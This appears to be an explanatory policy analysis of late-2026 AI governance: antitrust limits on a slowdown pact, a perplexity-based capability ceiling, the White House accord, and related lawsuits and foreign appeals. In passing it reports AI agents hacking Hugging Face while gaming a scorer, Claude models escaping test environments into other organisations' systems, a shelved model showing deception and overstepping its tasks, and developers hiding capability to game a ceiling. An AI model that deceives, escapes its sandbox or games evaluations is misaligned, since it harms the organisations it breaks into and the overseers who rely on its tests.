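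Sharing research on how to detect deception is much safer legally than agreeing to limit progress, because each company can still release what it likes when it likes. Amodei asked Washington for a narrow waiver to cover certain safety conversations between competitors. Governments would have to permit these talks but not join them. His plan also includes limits on progress, and permission to discuss a limit wouldn't let companies agree on one. They would need either a broader exemption or a law that imposed the limit. A law would avoid most of the problem, because companies could obey it without making an agreement with one another.

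*AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow exemption in July. It would cover sharing information about threats, which is useful, but it wouldn't cover slowing down. An American waiver also wouldn't protect the companies in Europe. Constantin notes that the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004, and that its only informal safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors is for sustainability.

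#### The lawsuit

Two days after Amodei's essay, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, accusing them of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want an injunction and treble damages (three times the actual loss). Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built their case almost entirely on public statements. They describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

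The plaintiffs may have trouble showing that they lost anything, because the defendants released so many models that autumn. The suit could still discourage cooperation, because it uses executives' public support for a slowdown as evidence against them. Companies wanting to avoid such a suit would have reason to discuss safety less openly, which would make it harder for outsiders to tell a safety agreement from a cartel.

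#### Guidance instead of an exemption

In the Washington Monthly article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse". They wanted a structure for safety talks that could serve until Washington had what they considered real leadership. The companies were already working together, which supports them on one point: rivals evidently can talk about safety without an exemption. But this cooperation doesn't show that the request was dishonest, because a binding limit on progress would carry far more legal risk than talks.

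Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the enforcement agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another cited the engineers' case to argue that agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to accept less competition in exchange for other benefits. A third thought the developers had shown that their incentives don't protect the public, and wanted advance regulation instead.

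Several experts suggested business review letters. A company describes its plan to the Justice Department, which says whether it would expect to sue. Developers could, for example, submit a plan to share test methods, with each company still deciding for itself when to release a model. A letter takes less time than a statute, and officials can withdraw it if the companies abuse it. But it states only the department's own intentions, so consumers could still sue.

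### A ceiling measured by perplexity

Any common limit needs a measure that works for every company. Several laws already use computing power, but developers keep getting more capability from the same amount. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. These included models that advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. California's SB 53 applies to models above 10²⁶ operations, so some of the world's most capable models may fall outside it, depending on how the state counts later stages of training.

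On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed a different measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He suggested comparing developers' models by perplexity and basing shared safety standards partly on it.

A language model first learns by predicting the next token, or word fragment, in an enormous amount of text. This stage is called pretraining. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is when it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Suppose a test contains only two tokens, and Model A gives the correct tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Their product is 1/16. Because there are two tokens, we take the square root, which is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse of 1/4, or 4, so the model is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options. Model B gives both correct tokens a probability of 1/2, so its perplexity is 2.

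Researchers usually report the logarithm, known as log-perplexity or loss, which is 1.39 for model A and 0.69 for model B. The table uses the OpenAI figures in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last two columns assume natural logarithms.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
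| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50–51% |

The differences look small because even a weak model can easily predict much of any text. Improvements come mostly from the hard parts, where a correct prediction may depend on following a long argument or understanding what a program does.

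Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken nearly three years at the old rate, but takes less than five months at the new one. This supports Amodei's claim that progress had sped up, although the change in OpenAI's figures dates from February, some months before he noticed a speed-up across the industry.

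#### What OpenAI proposed

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out two principles for superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people. There should be "evolving limits" on how far it exceeds human ability, and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each successive threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two men want AI companies to agree on the limits together. They suggested perplexity as the measure.

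Commenting on OpenAI's principles, the education researcher Stephen Downes called them a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh, but the principles do resemble the developers' own safety frameworks, which also let a company continue once it judges its safeguards adequate. A shared threshold would add to these by binding competitors at the same time, but only if someone other than the companies could decide whether the safeguards were sufficient. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki named no such judge.

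Pachocki also acknowledged that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, which could encourage risk-taking if the race model of Armstrong and colleagues is right. He thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this concern. Some of this risk is probably unavoidable, because companies can hardly agree on a ceiling if each keeps its own position secret.

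### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded on 4 December by publishing loss figures for the company's models and offering to work on shared measures. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) called loss an excellent research tool but warned that it had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) explains that Anthropic saw problems with limiting pretraining because companies would have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning and could use the delay to look for better training methods.

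Perplexity also misses much of what makes models capable, because it measures a model after pretraining, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and write code. Lorica gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated that capability among open-weight models with the same perplexity still rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the frontier would normally gain 20 points in a year, a perplexity ceiling would still allow about 10. Ivanov warned that the result might not apply to closed models. The estimate could also understate progress under a ceiling, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining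 would put more money and staff into other ways of improving their models.

Larsen and colleagues warn that companies could also game the measure, because a ceiling would give developers a reason to score badly. In an extreme case, a model that never produces the letter Z would give zero probability to any token containing it. One such token in the test text would make the model's perplexity infinite, yet the model could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick, but subtler ones would be harder to catch. To find them, auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the developer had hidden. Embedded evaluators could do this, but a company filling in a form each quarter could not credibly audit itself.

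Reinforcement learning rewards a model for scoring well, so it can teach the model to cheat if cheating earns the same reward. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to fool an automated scorer. A ceiling that moved effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning might slow progress somewhat but also make the resulting models harder to trust.

Larsen and colleagues share Anthropic's concern that companies under a ceiling would keep discovering better training methods they couldn't yet use. Capability could then jump if someone stole those methods or a company broke the agreement. Larsen and colleagues would also limit research on pretraining methods, though that would be harder to police because a new idea is much easier to hide than a large training run.

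They nevertheless support the proposal, even in its simplest form. A temporary delay still gives researchers time, and companies can correct a flawed standard once they have one. They also expect that an outside body could easily make a common set of test texts, which would solve a problem Pachocki himself raised. OpenAI measured its models on its own private code, so nobody can compare its 0.76 with another company's result.

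Each company's preference also matches its position in the race. Anthropic, which Karpf considered the leader, wants speed limits, and OpenAI wants a ceiling. Kaplan's technical objections are sound regardless of his company's interests, and so is Pachocki's case for some common measure. But the companies could disagree about the measure for a long time while both keep training.

### What the companies did meanwhile

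Two weeks after Altman's endorsement, OpenAI gave its best evidence that it meant to be more careful when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

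OpenAI gave up a planned launch in a competitive market, though no outsider forced it to. The sacrifice was limited, because a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, and OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026). In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

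Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, 58 days after Amodei's essay. This was consistent with his plan, since he had written that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's figures also include internal models from August, September and November. The November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and was significantly more capable than Fable 5.2. Anthropic was holding back its strongest model from the public, but its figures showed no sign that capability had begun to rise more slowly. Work on that model could have started before September, so a few months may be too short to show a change.

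On 18 November the nonprofit Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the company's decision to drop its unilateral pause commitments. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) lists the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark among the signers. The Center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (2026), reported more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

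The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they can't all have wanted the same thing from Anthropic. Their complaint about its conduct is still largely accurate. Anthropic could reply that independent graders had ranked it at or near the top of its industry, but being safer than its competitors doesn't mean it is safe.

The next day Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest initial public offering on record. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the shares rose 17% on their first day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. A public company can still accept a common limit, and Anthropic's legal form, a public benefit corporation, lets directors weigh its mission against profit. But investors who paid that price expect fast growth. A slowdown would now cost outside shareholders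 a great deal of money, and managers would have to explain it to them.

### Rivals outside any agreement

The companies that endorsed pacing are all American. The Chinese lab Moonshot took no part in their exchange, but it limited its own model in October by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

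Moonshot's choice shows that a rival outside the group may accept some loss of capability for safety. Removing the material also suits an open-weight model better than filters, because anyone who downloads the model can switch off a filter. But the new model was still far better at hacking than the old one. Moonshot published the new model's weights on 4 November, so others can train it on the material Moonshot removed.

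Raschka (2026) estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind. The gap in dangerous skills may be wider than the gap in general ability. In October, Epoch AI put the cybersecurity gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

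If American developers stopped at their current level and Moonshot kept its pace, an open-weight model might match them by about March 2027. Amodei's extra year or two would then require either China's cooperation or American companies' willingness to lose their lead. The American lead is probably larger than this estimate implies, because Raschka compared public models and the American labs have stronger unreleased ones. Developers that learn from the leaders' work might also slow down when the leaders do. Even so, Zuckerberg's warning is hard to dismiss for any slowdown much longer than a few months.

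Amodei proposes seeking agreement with China while maintaining export controls that restrict its access to advanced chips. The controls could lengthen the American lead and so allow a longer slowdown, but they also give Chinese officials reason to suspect that a proposed slowdown is another attempt to hold their country back. In November Amodei welcomed a new hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents. The hotline would help them respond to something like the Hugging Face attack, but it doesn't limit what either country's developers may build.

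## September to December 2026: the White House accord and its critics

On 29 September 2026, 17 days after Amodei called for a slowdown, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The accord sets no limit on how fast the companies may advance. The companies promised to control their own models, have insiders and outsiders check the controls, and have their directors supervise the checks. They did not agree on any dates until 3 December.

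### Who wrote it and who signed it

The accord was largely Mark Zuckerberg's idea. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced it to the previous week's White House state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg then drafted the text, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The other signers were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign.

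The accord is closer to the plan Meta published in August than to the plans of Meta's rivals. The accord and Meta's plan both rely on the company's own board, and neither lets anyone outside the company delay a release. The accord's main addition is an external auditor. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked for outsiders to examine frontier models before release, but the accord allows the outside assessment at any time.

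The people involved disagreed about what they had achieved. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reported that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Zuckerberg, like Amodei, called the accord a start.

### What the companies promised

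The text fits on one page, with a second for the signatures. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes most of it. Each company promised "four layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls must cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack into or otherwise enter systems in unintended ways.
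2. An internal team to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from everyone above and make sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. They accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, and promised to carry out the steps whether or not that happens, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

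The wording on hacking followed a series of incidents, the best known being OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta had also disclosed an incident, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Because the controls must cover training, they would apply even to models not meant for release, such as the OpenAI model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. This is an improvement on the White House commitments of 2023, which were mostly about models intended for public release.

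The promise to "empower" an internal team is harder to interpret, because the signers did not say whether the new teams will have the authority to stop tests. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the attack and that executives had pushed for faster testing, according to Duball's summary in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. If the report is right, OpenAI already had people who saw the problem but lacked the authority to stop the tests.

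### What "morally binding" means in law

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally binding. American courts generally enforce a promise if a statute requires it or if it is part of a contract, and a contract normally requires each side to give the other something. The government gave the companies nothing in the accord. If Meta never hired an auditor, no court would order it to hire one just because Zuckerberg had signed. The administration announced no means of enforcement.

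Trump also called the accord "almost like a constitution", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. But Americans can sue the government if they think it has violated the Constitution.

A company that broke its promises under the accord could still face legal trouble under other laws. If it told customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls when none had, it might violate consumer-protection law. Anthropic now has public shareholders, who could sue over such a false statement. A company that wrote the accord's controls into its safety framework would also have to follow them under California law, at least until it changed the framework. Companies can reduce these risks by promising less.

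Meta has worked under a binding version of this arrangement. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fined the company, then called Facebook, $5 billion for violating an earlier privacy order. The settlement required an independent privacy committee on the board and an outside assessor to review the company's privacy programme every two years. The accord has much the same structure, but the FTC could go back to court if Facebook didn't comply with the settlement.

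### The task force and its dates

Trump said at the signing that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", and that he would consult the industry before choosing someone to oversee it. The result was the Super Intelligence Force, a government task force that coordinates AI policy. IBTimes UK's *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' to Win AI Race* (2026) reported in October that its powers were unclear.

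Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. Its vice chairs include Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memo behind Anthropic's blacklisting, and Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman in 2025. Michael and Ferguson both attended the 3 December meeting where the task force and the six companies settled the first dates, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

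| Date | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for building technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent directors to check that it is keeping to the accord |

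The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) adds that the roadmaps will cover cybersecurity and biosecurity. The board meeting is a weaker promise than the other items because each company "will aim to" hold it, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company whose committee first met in April would not strictly have broken it.

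The task force and the companies also used the meeting to reassure the public about an AI discovery that had raised fears for older forms of encryption, repeating the government's view that such discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". That may well be true, but the task force is both pressing the companies to be safer and helping them calm the public, and those two jobs can conflict.

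The dates are still useful. For two months a company could have done nothing and claimed to be working on it, but from 1 January journalists can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is.

### What the dates leave open

Under the accord, auditors check whether controls are operating "as intended", and the company decides what is intended. For example, a developer might want its staff to review every alert about an AI agent's behaviour within seven days. If the auditor finds that they take five days on average, the control passes. The auditor isn't hired to judge whether seven days is a sensible target, even though an agent can break into another company's systems in a few hours.

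The minimum standards due in January could help if they were common to all six companies and strict enough, but the White House calls them "internal", which suggests that each company will write its own. They are also due a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so a company could hire its auditor before it has any standards for the auditor to check.

The auditor's report goes to the board committee. The signers did not promise to show it to the government or the public, or to let the auditor publish anything. METR and Apollo Research negotiated rights to publish, but an auditor hired under the accord might not have them. The company also chooses the auditor and presumably pays it, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there.

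Stan points out that there is no deadline for finishing an audit. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, have the work start in the summer and receive the report in 2028, by which time it would probably have replaced every model the auditor examined.

The signers also didn't agree on what happens after a bad result. If an auditor found that a company's monitoring missed half of its agents' attempts to escape from tests, the board committee would have to make sure someone fixed the monitoring. But the directors could allow a year for the repair and let the company keep training models in the meantime. Neither the auditor nor the task force could stop them under the accord.

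An unfavorable audit report would still have some effect, because the directors would have written notice of the danger. If the same fault later caused serious harm, they could hardly claim ignorance, and the victims' lawyers would ask for the report. This may be the accord's most practical sanction, but it depends on the auditor being candid, and a company that fears lawsuits has reason to prefer an auditor who puts less in writing.

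### Compared with the promises of 2023

The Trump administration never withdrew the voluntary commitments that companies made to the Biden White House in 2023, so the accord adds to them, though its scope is much narrower.

| Promised in 2023 | In the accord |
|---|---|
| Staff and outsiders attack models before release to find listed dangers | Companies monitor models in training and use; an outsider assesses the controls at no set time |
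| Companies share information about risks with governments and each other | Companies meet regularly to update standards |
| Companies protect unreleased model weights | No specific promise |
| Companies publish each significant model's capabilities, limits and safety tests | No promise |
| Companies reward outsiders who report flaws and mark AI-generated sound and images | No promise |
| Companies study risks to society and build AI for problems such as cancer | No promise |
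| No equivalent | An internal checking team, an external auditor and a board committee |

Wang and colleagues found that companies had kept about half of the 2023 promises on average. They recommended that future promises be precise, fit each company's role and be open to public checking.

The accord has become more precise since December. A promise to hire an auditor by a certain day is much clearer than most of the promises made in 2023. But several important terms are still undefined. "Independent" could describe an auditing firm that earns far more from advising a company than from auditing it, or a director who owes the seat to the founder. The signers didn't define "frontier model" either, so a developer could argue that a model doesn't qualify, as OpenAI did when it published no safety report for GPT-4.1.

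The accord is also better targeted in that nearly all its signers are frontier developers, whereas the 2023 list included firms such as Adobe and Palantir, which had few powerful models of their own. The exception is Nvidia, which matters mainly because it sells chips to the others. It made the same promises about models as they did, but none about chips. Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed in 2023, did not sign the accord, and neither did any foreign developer.

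The accord does worst on public checking. In 2023 the companies promised to publish their safety tests, though few did so fully. Under the accord, outsiders should be able to see the roadmap and perhaps the auditor's name. Wang and colleagues suggested a six-month progress report, which would be due at the end of March 2027, but the signers have promised no such report. Anyone repeating the 2023 scoring would therefore have to give most items a zero for lack of evidence.

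### The case for a flexible promise

The accord has defenders outside the White House. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Juan Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with room to innovate. He said companies also need that room to improve safety, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

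A flexible promise suits a field where tests become obsolete within months. If Congress had written detailed rules on monitoring AI agents in 2025, it probably would not have anticipated agents leaving each other messages during a test. Companies that meet regularly can update their practices much faster than a legislature can amend a law.

The accord is also quick. The six companies have promised to hire auditors by the end of 2026, while Illinois won't require yearly audits until 2028. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form or had promised them before. Anthropic has METR on its premises, and OpenAI has a safety committee on its board. The accord should make more difference at Meta and xAI, which both received a D or D− from the Future of Life Institute's graders in 2025. Even if it only brings those two up to the practice of the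 other developers, it will have done some good.

Trump himself argued that the government can't do the job. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he told reporters, citing the models' complexity. He preferred to trust the companies and have the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA catch anyone who misused AI. The same day, he promised never to "stifle" the technology.

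The complexity is real, but it is a weak reason for letting the companies check themselves. The government's own testers at CAISI already examine frontier models, and METR's investigators learned a great deal about OpenAI's agents in six days on site. The flexibility argument is stronger, but it applies only to the content of the tests. Even if the tests change every month, companies can still publish the results and audits can still have deadlines.

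### The critics

Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, told the Associated Press that he doubted it was wise to put "so much faith in self-policing". He thought it crucial that the labs' intentions match the public interest, and expected incidents like the recent hacks to do more damage as models improve. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, wanted legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" that lead developers to put other people at risk.

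Pascal's point about the race is the most serious objection. In the earlier two-firm example, each firm gained 24 by testing its model briefly, whatever its rival did. An audit that only the firm's own directors read barely reduces that gain. Audits would help more if the two firms could see each other's, because each could then stop being careful once the other did, and both would know it. The accord's regular meetings might allow some of this sharing, but the companies would have to be careful about antitrust law.

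The accord also does not meet the conditions Brookings had set for the companies' offer to the G7, which were a role for civil society and enforceable results. A president and six companies signed it, and one of those companies reportedly drafted it.

The companies will have to decide how much risk is tolerable when they write their minimum standards, and the people who would suffer from a mistake have no say in that. Public participation therefore matters more than it would if the accord covered only questions an engineer can decide, such as how to detect an agent that is leaving its test environment. Publishing a draft and allowing a few weeks for comments would be a modest remedy, and it wouldn't require a new law.

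### Investigators, courts and Congress

Trump left the FTC off his list of agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, but the agency was already investigating. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer-protection law, in an inquiry that began that summer. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

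The FTC can therefore compel companies to disclose information to the government, which the accord does not do. If a company refuses to hand over documents, the agency can ask a court to order the company to comply. At the end of an investigation, it can seek an order against unfair or deceptive practices, and a company that later violates the order risks a large fine like the one Facebook received. Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

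The FTC protects consumers, so it has a strong case if a company exaggerated its safeguards but a much weaker one if the company was honest about a dangerous model. It usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. Since the Supreme Court's ruling in June, the president controls the agency and could end the inquiry or aim it at a company he dislikes, which Anthropic has particular reason to worry about.

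#### The lawsuits

On 12 November the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The plaintiffs want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Their case relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and on the company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

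A court could in principle do more than anyone else in this section, because an injunction would bind all five companies at once and any company that ignored it would be in contempt. But such a broad order is unlikely. Under California's unfair competition law, a private plaintiff must show that it lost money or property, which is hard when the main harm is a catastrophe that hasn't happened. The judge would also have to decide how advanced is too advanced without a statute as a guide. A narrower order seems more likely, and even a failed case may force the companies to produce internal documents.

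The September antitrust suit accuses four of the same companies of illegally agreeing to slow down. A developer could therefore deny in one court that it agreed to slow down while arguing in another that it is careful enough to be allowed to continue.

Another case, a class action over the Hugging Face attack, concerns harm that has already happened. It accuses OpenAI of violating California's law on computer intrusion and argues that the agents' autonomy is no defence, according to Duball. If the plaintiffs win, the court could make OpenAI pay damages, which would show every developer roughly what a runaway agent costs. That would address part of Pascal's complaint, since a company that has to pay for the damage has more reason to test fully. Anthropic has already warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in its share prospectus.

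#### The new Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judges that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It adds that pro-safety campaign groups did well, the industry's groups did poorly, and strong legislation has become much more likely.

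A congressional committee can demand documents and testimony without the president's agreement. If the companies keep to their schedule, their minimum standards will be ready in the new Congress's first month, and a committee could ask to see them and, later, the audits. That would provide some of the public scrutiny the accord lacks.

Passing a law is much harder. Trump opposes federal legislation on AI safety and can veto it, and overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Bills from the old Congress, including the FRONTIER Act, lapse unless they pass before it ends. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the outgoing House, said after the White House meeting that technology had made an earlier House task force's proposals "obsolete" and that consensus was "elusive". The most likely compromise may be a law based on the four steps in the text Trump signed. He has already half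 accepted this, because the text anticipates turning those steps into law. Congress could start with a deadline for the audits and a requirement to send the results to CAISI.

### Appeals from abroad

Eight days before the accord, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published an appeal to keep the most advanced AI models under human control. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) cites recent cases of AI systems getting around the safeguards in tests. The appeal had 22 signers at first, all leaders, from 20 countries, according to the Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), and more joined later. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the signers want mandatory testing and perhaps an international oversight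 body.

The appeal can't compel a developer to do anything, but its signers have powers of their own. The most important signer is the European Commission, which can already test a model and restrict its sale in the EU. The other governments could pass laws that require testing, but most have no frontier developer at home and could only keep a model out of their markets. A small country that did so alone would probably lose access to the model without getting the developer to change it.

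On 9 November France, Canada, Bahrain, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. Four civil society groups also signed, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. In the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), the signers promised to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, and create a public repository for them. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that the companies also promised to share warnings about serious incidents.

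The Paris Call provides better for public checking than the accord does. If the signers keep their promises, researchers will be able to compare AI developers the way King and Lenox compared chemical companies.

But the Paris Call is also voluntary. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that it has no deadlines or common risk limits and promises outside testing only "where appropriate". Signers agreed to comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. That promise has some force in the EU, where the companies have to follow the AI Act anyway, but very little in the United States, where no federal authority has set such standards. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, nor did Google or Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed both the Paris Call and the accord.

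Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He can raise the subject with governments but can't make them agree. UN General Assembly resolutions do not bind members, a treaty binds only the countries that ratify it, and the United States and China can each veto binding Security Council decisions. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments. Trump has said he sees little reason to cooperate much with China on AI while the United States is ahead.
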